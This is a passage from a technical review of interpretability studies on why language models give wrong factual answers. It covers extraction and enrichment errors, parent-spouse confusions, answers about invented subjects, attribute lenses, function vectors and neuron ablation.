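| Share of queries answered correctly | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Number of wrong answers | 25,478 | 31,110 | 23,831 |
| Extraction errors | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |
| Enrichment errors | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |

By these figures, the right answer was available in most of the errors that Llama-2 and Pythia made. But an answer can easily pass the test by chance, because it needs a high rank in only one layer. A word with a random rank in every layer would reach the top 1% at least once in 32 layers with probability $1 - 0.99^{32}$, or 27.5%. For GPT-J's 28 layers the probability is 24.5%, not far below the 32.7% in the table. This baseline is rough, since neighbouring layers give similar rankings and place names probably outrank word fragments for almost any subject. Llama-2's 77.9% is far above it, but GPT-J's extraction errors may include many where the model had no useful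 information about the answer.

A second measurement comes closer to measuring selection. For each subject, the researchers took the 100 tokens that the MLPs had raised most and measured how much the attention update at the final token favoured the right answer over them. Attention separated the right answer from these competitors when the model answered correctly, but did not do so effectively in either kind of error.

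In a causal test, they also added random noise to the subject's embeddings, kept the noise that made the model prefer the right answer to the wrong one, and swapped single internal vectors between the noisy run and the original. The vectors that mattered most came from early MLPs at the subject for enrichment errors, and from late attention layers at the final token for extraction errors. So the two groups differ in which vectors matter most, as well as in the rank used to define them.

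None of this shows that the extraction errors are related but wrong, because the split depends only on the rank of the right answer, not on what the wrong answer was. If Honolulu reaches the top 1%, "Chicago" and "Portland" both count as extraction errors. If it doesn't, both count as enrichment errors, even though Chicago is a true attribute of Obama.

The nearest thing to a check on the wrong answers is a measure of association, the inner product between the embedding of the subject and that of an answer:

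| Average over the three models | Enrichment errors | Extraction errors |
|---|---|---|
| Association of subject with right answer | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| Association of subject with wrong answer | 0.81 | 1.69 |
| Share of noise samples that left the wrong answer ahead | 86% | 45% |
| Uncertainty of the prediction (entropy) | 4.54 | 4.76 |

Yu, Cao and colleagues conclude that, in extraction errors, a strong prior link between the subject and the wrong answer overrides the right one. One would expect this of Obama and Chicago. But the wrong answer has the stronger link in both types of error, and the ratio is larger for enrichment errors (1.7 against 1.4). An embedding can also link a name to a word that isn't a true attribute of the person under any relation. For example, a Polish-sounding surname might be linked to Warsaw. They also write that the model is less certain when it makes enrichment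 errors, but their reported entropy is higher, meaning less certainty, for extraction errors.

The share of errors that look like failures of selection depends heavily on the test. When Cheang and colleagues blocked attention to the subject, they found that only 16% of LLaMA-3-8B's errors depended strongly on it. The models and data differ, but the gap between 16% and 78% is too large to treat the two categories as the same. The right answer can be available in the subject's vector even when the error depends little on what the model read from the subject.

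*From Architecture to Output* (2026) gives a further reason for caution about blaming attention heads. It compared five Pythia models with Mamba models of matching size and training data. Mamba has no attention, yet the two kinds of model failed equally often when recalling facts unaided. If faulty attention heads caused most of Pythia's errors, one might expect a model without them to do better or worse. Equal failure rates don't show that the errors are of the same kind, though, and Mamba also has to pick one attribute out of many. The paper also reports that three instruction-tuned models usually lacked the correct answers to questions about obscure subjects, and it attributes those errors to missing knowledge.

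### Two true names in competition

Family relations provide a better test, because the answers for a person's mother and father are both people's names. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) studied these relations mainly in Llama-2 7B.

They began with correct answers to one-step prompts such as "Mozart's mother is" and "Mozart's father is". The vector at "Mozart's" is the same in both. At each layer, they measured how much higher the right parent scored than the other. They found no useful gap at the name, but one appeared at the relation word and the final token after the layers in which attention extracts attributes from the name. They conclude that deeper MLP and attention units combine Mozart's attributes with the word "mother" to produce "Maria". This is evidence that the relation selects between two attributes of nearly the same type, which Chughtai and colleagues'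 prompts could not provide. It also suggests where a confusion between parents is likely to arise. However, first names usually show gender, so a general preference for women's names after "mother" could account for part of the gap.

They then turned to failures on two-step prompts. "Mozart's mother's spouse is" has the answer Leopold. The researchers took 568 prompts of this form in which every answer is a person, and compared the scores of three names:

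| Highest-scoring of the three names | In the Mozart example | Share of 568 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Leopold | 52.3% |
| Answer to the first step only | Maria, his mother | 42.4% |
| Second relation applied to the original person | Constanze, his wife | 5.3% |

The comparison allowed only related errors, because both wrong names are true of Mozart. The split between those names is more informative. In almost nine errors out of ten, the model preferred the answer to the first step.

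This happens because the attention mask prevents the vector at "mother" from depending on the later word "spouse". The vector is therefore the same as in "Mozart's mother is", where the late layers at that position already favour "Maria". The model drew on this position much more in the failures than in the successes, and did so at about layer 28 of 32, leaving only a few layers to look up Maria's husband. So reading the position raised Leopold's score a little and Maria's more. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B showed a similar pattern.

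So the wrong attribute can win because another relation in the prompt has delivered it at full strength, and the weak-arrival hypothesis is not needed to explain these cases. A one-step question has no such intermediate answer, so the 42.4% is weak evidence of how often a model would give Obama's workplace as his birthplace.

### How often the error occurs

There appears to be no published rate of related-but-wrong answers for single facts in pretrained models. The only direct measurement is in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, where they made up 78% to 84% of errors in undersized single-layer networks. The paper leaves the test on pretrained models to future work. In the same networks, about 3% of errors were the right relation's attribute for a similar subject, and about another 3% were words with vectors close to the right answer's. The paper's example of a parallel in real language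 models is a confusion of one capital city with another. That is an error within R, like answering Belgium instead of France, and would belong with these rarer kinds.

Surveys of errors in larger models don't sort them by whether the model extracted the wrong attribute. *Beyond Questions* (2026) used an automatic judge to compare facts stated by 20 models with reference data, and found contradictions in 7.0% of cases overall, from 2.0% for GPT-5 Mini to 18.2% for Llama 4 Scout. One model gave the cinematographer Robbie Ryan's birth year as 1977 when it was 1970. Another described the photographer Marie-Françoise Plissart as French when she is Belgian. Plissart has published in French, so the model could have given her language instead of her nationality. It could also have guessed from her name, and a list of contradictions doesn't show which happened.

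Other work explains why such errors might be common but doesn't count them. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that models merge several true facts into a false one even if their training text contains only true statements. It attributes this to models neglecting some of the conditions in a query, partly because the training data are unbalanced. On this account, a model would give a related-but-wrong answer about Obama's birthplace when his name overshadows "born in". But the relation can also overshadow the name, which would give a city with no link to Obama, so overshadowing covers more than related-but-wrong answers. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports that overshadowing errors become more frequent as the dominant knowledge becomes more popular and longer relative to the rest, and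 as models get larger. If that extends to two facts about one person, a larger model would not necessarily give fewer related-but-wrong answers.

### Wrong answers about subjects that don't exist

A model can also give a confident wrong answer when there is no attribute to extract. Lu and colleagues invented 200 subjects for each of 15 relations and asked four instruction-tuned models (Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) about them. For example, a model answered "United States" when asked which country "Tedoso Hall" is in. Because the subjects are fictional, the researchers counted any specific answer as a hallucination and any refusal as correct. A check against Wikipedia and Wikidata flagged 5 of the 3,000 prompts as possible matches to something real.

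They wanted to know whether models invent answers more readily for linear relations. They fitted an affine map for each relation on real facts and measured how much closer it brought the subject's vector to the answer's vector on facts held out from the fit:

$$\Delta\cos = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\cos(W s + b,\; o) - \cos(s, o)\bigr]$$

Here $s$ is the vector for the subject and $o$ the vector for the answer, each averaged over the tokens of the name. A high value means that one map works well for the whole relation. Across the 15 relations, this value correlated with the rate of invented answers at 0.66 in Gemma, 0.58 in Llama, 0.84 in Mistral and 0.60 in Qwen. The models tended to name a country for a nonexistent landmark but to decline to name the father of a nonexistent person.

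Lu and colleagues propose that a map shared by a whole relation returns something plausible for any input, including a name the model has never seen, but they stress that they have no direct evidence for this mechanism. A competing explanation is that linear relations tend to have few possible answers, which makes guessing easy. When the researchers adjusted for the effective number of answers, the association stayed positive but lost statistical significance, although it held under five other controls of this kind. The absolute rates also depend on the prompt. Most of the models almost entirely stopped inventing answers when instructed to reply "I don't know" if they did not know.

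This error differs from answering "Chicago" for Obama. S is empty for Tedoso Hall, so "United States" can't be one of its attributes under another relation. It comes from R, as a plausible answer for the relation, and no head has extracted the wrong attribute from the subject.

Lu and colleagues also examined 13,960 wrong answers that the same four models gave about real subjects over the 15 relations. An automatic judge rated 80.9% of them as plausible fillers, meaning real entities of the kind the question asked for. This figure doesn't measure how many were true attributes of the subject, since "Chicago" and "Portland" would both pass for a birthplace. Answers of the wrong type, such as Paris for a country, would be among the other 19.1%, along with invented names and replies such as "None". The additive account predicts wrong-type answers when the relation signal is weak, so that mechanism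 can explain at most about a fifth of these errors. This limit is approximate because people agreed with the judge on 87% of a sample of 120 answers.

### Checking wrong answers against the subject's other attributes

Counting related-but-wrong answers requires a list of each subject's other attributes and a way to account for chance matches. "United States" and "London" are true of many people under some relation, so a model that gave these answers regardless of the subject would often appear to have picked a related attribute. Shuffling the subjects, so that each wrong answer is compared with a different subject's attributes, measures how often that happens.

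1. Choose a few hundred subjects and compile their attributes under many relations, such as birthplace, place of work, university, place of death and spouse. Together these approximate S.
2. Ask the model about one relation, in at least two wordings, and collect its wrong answers.
3. Check each wrong answer against the same subject's attributes under the other relations. Call the share that match $m$.
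4. Assign each wrong answer at random to another subject from the same question, and check it against that subject's other attributes. Use only subjects for whom the answer would also have been wrong, since a real wrong answer is never the correct one. Repeat this many times and call the average share that match $c$.
5. Estimate the share $p$ of errors that are related to the subject beyond coincidence.

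The last step assumes that related errors always match and that all others match at the shuffled rate:

$$m = p + (1-p)\,c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{m - c}{1 - c}$$

With invented counts for three questions, the calculation looks like this:

| Question | Wrong answers | Match another attribute of the subject | Match after shuffling | Estimated share related to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
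| City of birth | 400 | 120 (30%) | 20 (5%) | 26% |
| Country of citizenship | 400 | 140 (35%) | 132 (33%) | 3% |
| Father | 200 | 10 (5%) | 1 (0.5%) | 4.5% |

Citizenship has the highest raw match rate, but nearly all of its matches are coincidental because a few countries appear in most people's records. For birthplace, 25 of the 30 percentage points remain after subtracting the shuffled baseline, and the estimate is about 105 related-but-wrong answers out of 400.

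Even the 26% estimate may be too high. Suppose the model doesn't know where a Polish engineer was born and guesses Warsaw from the surname. Many Polish engineers have worked in Warsaw, so the guess will often match where he worked, but it usually won't match where a person picked at random from the whole list worked. Shuffling only among people of the same country and profession corrects for this. If the shuffled matches then rose from 20 to 60, the estimate would fall to about 18%. Those remaining matches would depend on something the model associates with that particular person.

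The second wording in step 2 separates two kinds of error that may look identical. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines a *semantic illusion* as a wrong answer to a question that the same model can answer correctly in the same or an equivalent form, and a *confabulation* as a wrong answer that fills a gap where the knowledge is missing or inaccessible. A model that answers "Chicago" to one wording and "Honolulu" to another had access to the right answer and failed to select it, which points clearly to extraction. If it answers "Chicago" to every wording, the error is harder to interpret. The model may never have learned the birthplace and may have given the city it most closely associates with the person, or a strong association could have overridden the right city each time.

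### Answers that look related but wrong, and some that hide it

Shuffling removes coincidences but leaves any confound specific to the subject, such as an ambiguous question. Michael Jordan was born in Brooklyn and grew up in North Carolina, so either is a correct answer to where he is "from". If the answer key lists only one, the other will be counted as an error and will match his attributes, as it would for very few other people. Lu and colleagues warn that some of the 13,960 wrong answers in their data may likewise be valid alternatives or true at another date, especially for occupations and chief executives.

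Answers at another level of detail cause the same problem. If a model gives "Hawaii" as Obama's birthplace, the answer matches his state of birth and almost nobody else's, so it would count as strong evidence of wrong extraction even though the model was only less precise. A geographical database can identify answers that name a larger area containing the correct place, and these belong in a separate count.

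Scoring by first token has the opposite effect and hides related-but-wrong answers, such as the wrong university when both names begin with "University". Rohweder and colleagues found this problem is worse for parents, where 61% of the mothers and 58% of the fathers share a first token with someone else on the list. Yu, Cao and colleagues also accepted any first token that begins the right answer, so they did not count these mistakes as errors. Using first tokens for the shuffled test as well would match "University" to nearly every graduate and raise both $m$ and $c$. Letting the model finish its answer and comparing complete names avoids the problem, and Rohweder and colleagues recommend this for future datasets.

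Shared names also make it harder to tell what went wrong, because the model may have answered correctly about someone else. When Rohweder and colleagues applied their entity lens to the actor Barry Sobel, the top five words included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. For Rolf Thommessen, whom the dataset lists as an actor, the top word was the beginning of "whistleblower", apparently because a Norwegian law firm called Thommessen is known for its whistleblowing service. The last part of a name seems to dominate, whatever the first name. The lens reads these words from the subject's vector, so they are not recorded answers, but an answer based on the vector for Barry Sobel would be true of the rabbi and false of the actor.

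The shuffled test would count that answer as an unrelated error. The test that Yu, Cao and colleagues used would probably classify it as an enrichment failure, since the actor's attributes never reach a high rank, although the model may have enriched the rabbi's name correctly. To catch such cases, a researcher can first ask the model who Barry Sobel is, or repeat the question with a description such as "the actor Barry Sobel". If the description alone corrects the answer, the model had stored the fact but answered about the wrong person.

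## Correcting the answer from inside the model

If a model says Obama was born in Chicago only because it selects the wrong attribute, a researcher who can read its vector for Obama should find Honolulu there. Strengthening the relation signal at the final token should then produce the right answer without adding any facts. Conversely, weakening that signal in a prompt the model answers correctly should produce "Chicago".

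These interventions test causes more directly than comparing right and wrong answers does. But when one corrects the answer, the added signal may have supplied what was missing, or it may have pushed the model so strongly towards the right answer that the original cause of the error no longer mattered.

### Reading out an answer the model does not give

The *attribute lens* of Hernandez and colleagues takes an LRE, their linear approximation of how a model decodes one relation, and applies it to any vector inside the model. For a relation $r$ and an internal vector $h$, it computes

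$$D\bigl(\text{LRE}_r(h)\bigr)$$

where $D$ is the step that turns an output vector into token scores. The logit lens applies $D$ to $h$ directly, whereas the attribute lens estimates what the model would say if the prompt had asked for $r$. As GPT-J read "Bill Bradley was a", a lens for sport and a lens for universities each brought out attributes of Bradley, a former senator who played basketball and studied at Princeton. The prompt mentions neither subject.

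The researchers tested whether the lens can find knowledge that the model fails to state. They took facts that GPT-J normally gets right and wrote two kinds of prompts to make it answer falsely, with 11,891 prompts of each kind. The first kind contained a false statement twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then began the sentence a third time. The second contained the false statement once, with an instruction to repeat it exactly. The researchers applied the lens at the last mention of the subject and recorded how often the true answer ranked near the top.

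| | True answer ranked 1st | In the top 2 | In the top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, false statement repeated | 2% | 33% | 41% |
| Attribute lens, false statement repeated | 54% | 65% | 71% |
| GPT-J, told to repeat | 3% | 17% | 25% |
| Attribute lens, told to repeat | 63% | 73% | 78% |

The vector at "England" usually still yields "London" even when the model is about to write "Oslo". The last "England" comes after "Oslo" in the prompt, so its vector could have picked up the false claim. The lens's first-place scores are also close to 59%, the average faithfulness of GPT-J's LREs on ordinary prompts. This comparison is rough because the average weights every relation equally, but it suggests that many of the lens's misses come from the LRE rather than from a missing fact.

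GPT-J took the wrong answer in this example, Oslo, from the prompt. Oslo is a capital but not an attribute of England, so it belongs to R and not to S, and the error isn't a related-but-wrong answer. The experiment shows that a correct attribute can remain in the subject's vector while a competing signal determines the output. It can't show how often this happens in unprompted errors, because the researchers chose facts they already knew the model could recall.

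The lens's output would be harder to interpret on a question about Obama's birthplace. If it returned Honolulu when the model had said Chicago, that would be good evidence of a selection failure. But if it returned Chicago, we wouldn't know whether Honolulu was absent or the lens had read out the most prominent city, as LREs sometimes do. For a relation that LREs rarely reproduce, such as a person's father, we would learn almost nothing from a miss.

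### Adding a relation to the final token

Reading the model with the lens doesn't change its answer. To change the answer, a researcher can add to its activations a vector that represents the relation. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found such vectors using prompts that show a task by example, such as a list of countries with their capitals followed by a new country. The prompt never names the relation, so the model has to infer it from the pairs.

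They built a function vector in four steps.

1. For each attention head, they averaged its output at the last token over many prompts that show the task $t$. Call this average $\bar a_h^{\,t}$.
2. They scrambled the examples, pairing each country with a random capital, so that the prompt no longer showed the right mapping.
3. They ran the model on the scrambled prompt with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They repeated this for every head and averaged the gains over many tasks.
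4. They took the set $\mathcal{A}$ of heads with the largest average gains (ten of GPT-J's 448) and added up their averages for the task:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_h^{\,t}$$

They then added $v_t$ to the final token's vector about a third of the way through the network. The next table gives the average accuracy on six tasks, including capitals, antonyms and French translation. The researchers counted only items that the model could answer after ten correct examples, so the fact was available to it.

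| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Scrambled examples | Scrambled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (2021) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (2022) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These gains show that adding a relation at the final token is enough to bring out a known answer. But the failures they repair differ from the Obama and Chicago example. In the condition without examples, the prompt gives only the input and doesn't ask for anything about it, so most of the "errors" aren't wrong answers. For example, GPT-J continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese. With the vector for capitals, it continued with Amsterdam. The vector replaced prominent associations of the Netherlands with the attribute for one particular relation.

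The vector for capitals resembles the output of a relation head. When Todd and colleagues decoded it into words, the top five were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. To test whether the vector works only by making such words more likely, they built a substitute that decodes to the same 100 top words with the same probabilities. The substitute reached 58% on capitals, against 83% for the original, so much of the original's effect could come from favouring capitals in general. On four of the other five tasks, the substitute scored below 6%. A fixed list of favoured words could hardly work for antonyms, since "hot" has to give "cold" and "cold" has to give "hot". Adding the original vectors in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that later layers have to act on them.

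This bears on the dispute over whether models select by relation or only add up scores. A function vector can trigger a computation that depends on the subject in ways a plain sum can't reproduce. But a sum is often enough for capitals, and none of the six tasks requires choosing between two attributes of the same type.

One experiment did overcome real failures. Todd and colleagues wanted the capital of the last country in a list, and they combined vectors for simpler tasks:

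$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{last item}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{first item}}$$

This time they did not filter out items that GPT-J got wrong. The model was right 32% of the time with ten worked examples and 60% of the time with the combined vector and no examples. So for at least 28% of the lists, it could produce the answer but did not do so from the examples. They report accuracy but not the wrong answers. These may have been capitals of other countries in the list, which would be errors about the subject. The same arithmetic did badly on French translation, with 6% accuracy, compared with 45% from examples.

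Adding a relation can also affect more than the answer. In GPT-J, the vector for French translation sometimes turned the whole sentence into French after translating the one word, though this is less surprising because the researchers kept adding it at every new token. The method also doesn't work in every model. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) built function vectors for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models from 16 to 80 heads, depending on model size, but could not get them to induce a task without examples in Gemma 3. The vectors that did work came mostly from the colons in the prompt format, so the position from which a researcher takes the relation matters.

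### Strengthening recall in other languages

*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) started from errors that a model makes on prompts not designed to cause them. The study tested Llama-3.2-3B (2024) on 477 facts in each of six languages, such as a country's main religion or the instrument a musician plays. The model had to give the answer as the next token. It was right on 21.3% of the 2,385 prompts in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish.

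They followed each answer through the layers with the logit lens at the final token. When the model was right, the English word for the answer usually ranked first by around layer 21 of 28, and the word in the prompt's language overtook it in the last layers. They conclude that the model recalls the fact in English and then translates it. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English word ranked first at layer 21, but the model failed to translate it into the prompt's language. They treat the other 78.3%, where the correct English word did not rank first at that layer, as failures of recall.

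This split depends heavily on the layer. At layer 26, the right English word ranked first in 51% of the errors, though the test is loose because it also accepts a fragment of the answer. About a quarter of the correct answers had no English answer ranked first at layer 21 either. So the model may also reach answers without going through English, and "failure of recall" may include cases where the lens missed the answer.

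The researchers then used the logit lens to look for the relation at the final token. Before the answer appears there, the lens often shows a word for the relation, such as "religion". At layer 16, this word ranked first for 43.3% of English prompts and 32.7% of prompts in other languages. This fits the weak arrival explanation, which predicts that less of the relation reaches the final token in languages where the model makes more mistakes. But the researchers compared languages, not right and wrong answers, and the model may also recognise names less well in Japanese than in English.

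Their attention-head experiment does compare right and wrong answers. For each relation, they found the five heads that mattered most for English prompts and switched them off on prompts in other languages. This clearly hurt the model's performance on prompts it had answered correctly but had almost no effect on those it had answered wrongly, so these heads contributed little when the model erred. The important heads also differed between relations, for example between a book's language and an animal's biological class. This fits the idea that the heads respond to the relation, but they may instead respond to the kind of subject, since books and animals differ in that too.

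#### Two vectors and their effect

The first intervention targets translation. The model translated 56.1% of the answers correctly when asked directly, far more than it got right when it had to recall them. Lu and colleagues averaged the final token's vector over translation prompts, subtracted the average over recall prompts, and added the difference at layer 21. Among prompts where the right English word appeared in the middle layers, the share with a correct final answer rose from 39.6% to 67.7%, averaged over the five languages.

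The second targets recall. They averaged the final token's vector over prompts that began with five worked examples, pooling all ten relations and all the languages, then doubled the result and added it at layer 3. Unlike a function vector, this *recall vector* doesn't represent any one relation, such as religion or currency, so the relation has to come from the prompt.

The table gives accuracy on held-out facts.

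| Language | No intervention | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.4% | 24.7% | 36.3% | 41.8% |
| Japanese | 6.5% | 19.5% | 31.5% | 33.9% |
| Korean | 10.5% | 24.2% | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| French | 46.4% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 48.4% |
| Spanish | 36.2% | 41.2% | 54.0% | 52.8% |
| English | 61.3% | 58.9% | 72.2% | 63.7% |

The combined gain is about 39 points in Chinese and about 21 points on average outside English, slightly above the paper's headline figures of 37.6 and 19.04. Accuracy in French barely changed. Fine-tuning the model on the training facts gave higher accuracy overall, and asking it to translate the question, answer in English and translate back gave lower accuracy.

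The recall vector also raised accuracy in English by 11 points, so part of the problem it corrects is unrelated to language. After the intervention, the relation word ranked first at the final token more often, and switching off the important English heads now made the answers worse. Both changes would be expected if a stronger relation signal had brought those heads back into use.

Five worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect inside the model. The relation and then the English answer appeared more often, at rates closer to those for English prompts, and accuracy improved in every language. The examples also gave higher accuracy than the two vectors, although the recall vector made the relation word appear more often. A clear relation at the final token is therefore not enough on its own. Examples also show the form and language the answer should take, which matters when an answer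 that begins with "called" or an article is counted as wrong. Some of the gain from the recall vector may likewise come from prompting the model to answer at once.

#### What kind of errors these were

Lu and colleagues did not sort the errors by whether the wrong answer was true of the subject, so their published accuracy figures count both kinds together. Some wrong answers were clearly not true of the subject. Before the translation vector was added, the top word in the late layers was often nonsense, such as "WHAT" instead of "mammals". Others could be related but wrong. For example, one prompt asks for Beethoven's birth country, and a model that answered "Austria", where he spent most of his career, would make the same mistake as with Obama and Chicago.

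One failure of the translate-and-back method looks related but has a different cause. Asked in Chinese about the original language of the novel *Notre-Dame de Paris*, the model translated the question as one about the cathedral and answered "Latin". That is a reasonable answer about the cathedral, so the model had changed the subject and kept the relation.

The main side effect they measured was on English prompts. The translation vector lowered English accuracy by 2.4 points, and the two vectors together raised it by 2.4. They did not test whether the recall vector makes the model worse at recalling other facts about the same subject, which fact edits often do.

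### Weakening the relation

A rescue shows that strengthening the relation signal is enough to correct an answer. The opposite test is whether weakening that signal is enough to cause the error, as the additive account predicts. Wang and colleagues' transplants produced related-but-wrong answers, but they replaced the relation signal rather than weakening it.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) offers a setting for such a test in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The study breaks the model's activity into features, patterns that each correspond roughly to one concept, and traces how they influence one another. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activates features for Dallas, then Texas, and combines the "Texas" features with "capital" features to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the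 model answered "Sacramento".

This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step, since the answer changed to match the swap. However, the induced error is not a related-but-wrong answer, because Sacramento is not an attribute of Dallas. The swap changed the subject of the second step and left the relation intact. Weakening the relation would require turning down the "capital" features and leaving "Texas" on. If prominence then decides the answer, the model should name something else tied to Dallas or Texas, such as the state itself or another of its cities. An unrelated capital would instead suggest that the subject signal was weak.

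Liu and colleagues weakened relations in Llama-2 by switching off the 3,000 neurons most specific to each one, but accuracy fell to zero only for landmarks' countries in the 13-billion-parameter model. The effect depended on the relation and on how many neurons were switched off. In the 7-billion-parameter model, switching off 50 neurons cut accuracy on stars' constellations from 80% to 50%, while accuracy on people's occupations was still about 20% after 50,000 were switched off.

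Most of the losses occurred only when both groups of neurons were removed. Across the 12 relations, 103 answers survived the removal of the first 1,000 neurons but failed when the researchers removed all 3,000. Removing only the other 2,000 broke 25 of these answers. So there may be no single point where the relation enters the model's computation, and a moderate loss of signal may change only the answers that were already close to failing.

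Liu and colleagues estimated how common each fact was by counting the documents in a large public text collection that mention both subject and answer, since Llama-2's training data is undisclosed. In most relations, the facts that failed were rarer than those that survived, though the difference was statistically significant only in the 13-billion-parameter model ($p$ = 0.03, against 0.11). This agrees with the condition for an error in an additive model, where an answer with a strong link to the subject can lose more of its support from the relation before the model gets it wrong.

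The study measures accuracy on only the first two tokens of the answer, so we can't tell whether the models then named another attribute of the subject, a different member of R or nothing sensible. If a model asked for a company's chief executive gave its headquarters, that would support the weak-arrival hypothesis, while a random executive's name would count against it.

The side effects are better documented. Removing the neurons for a person's sport also lowered accuracy on the position they play, but removing those for position didn't affect the sport, probably because the position depends on the sport. Removing up to a few thousand neurons had little effect on other relations on average, but removing 50,000 neurons for a company's headquarters brought accuracy on every relation close to zero.

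In the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on people's mothers rose after the researchers switched off the neurons of five of the other 11 relations, most of them not closely related to mothers. In both models, switching off the neurons for chief executives slightly improved accuracy on company headquarters. If those neurons had been promoting the executive's name whenever a company was mentioned, some of the corrected errors would have been related-but-wrong answers. But the gain is small and could equally come from removing general noise, as the improvement on mothers after switching off mostly unrelated neurons suggests.
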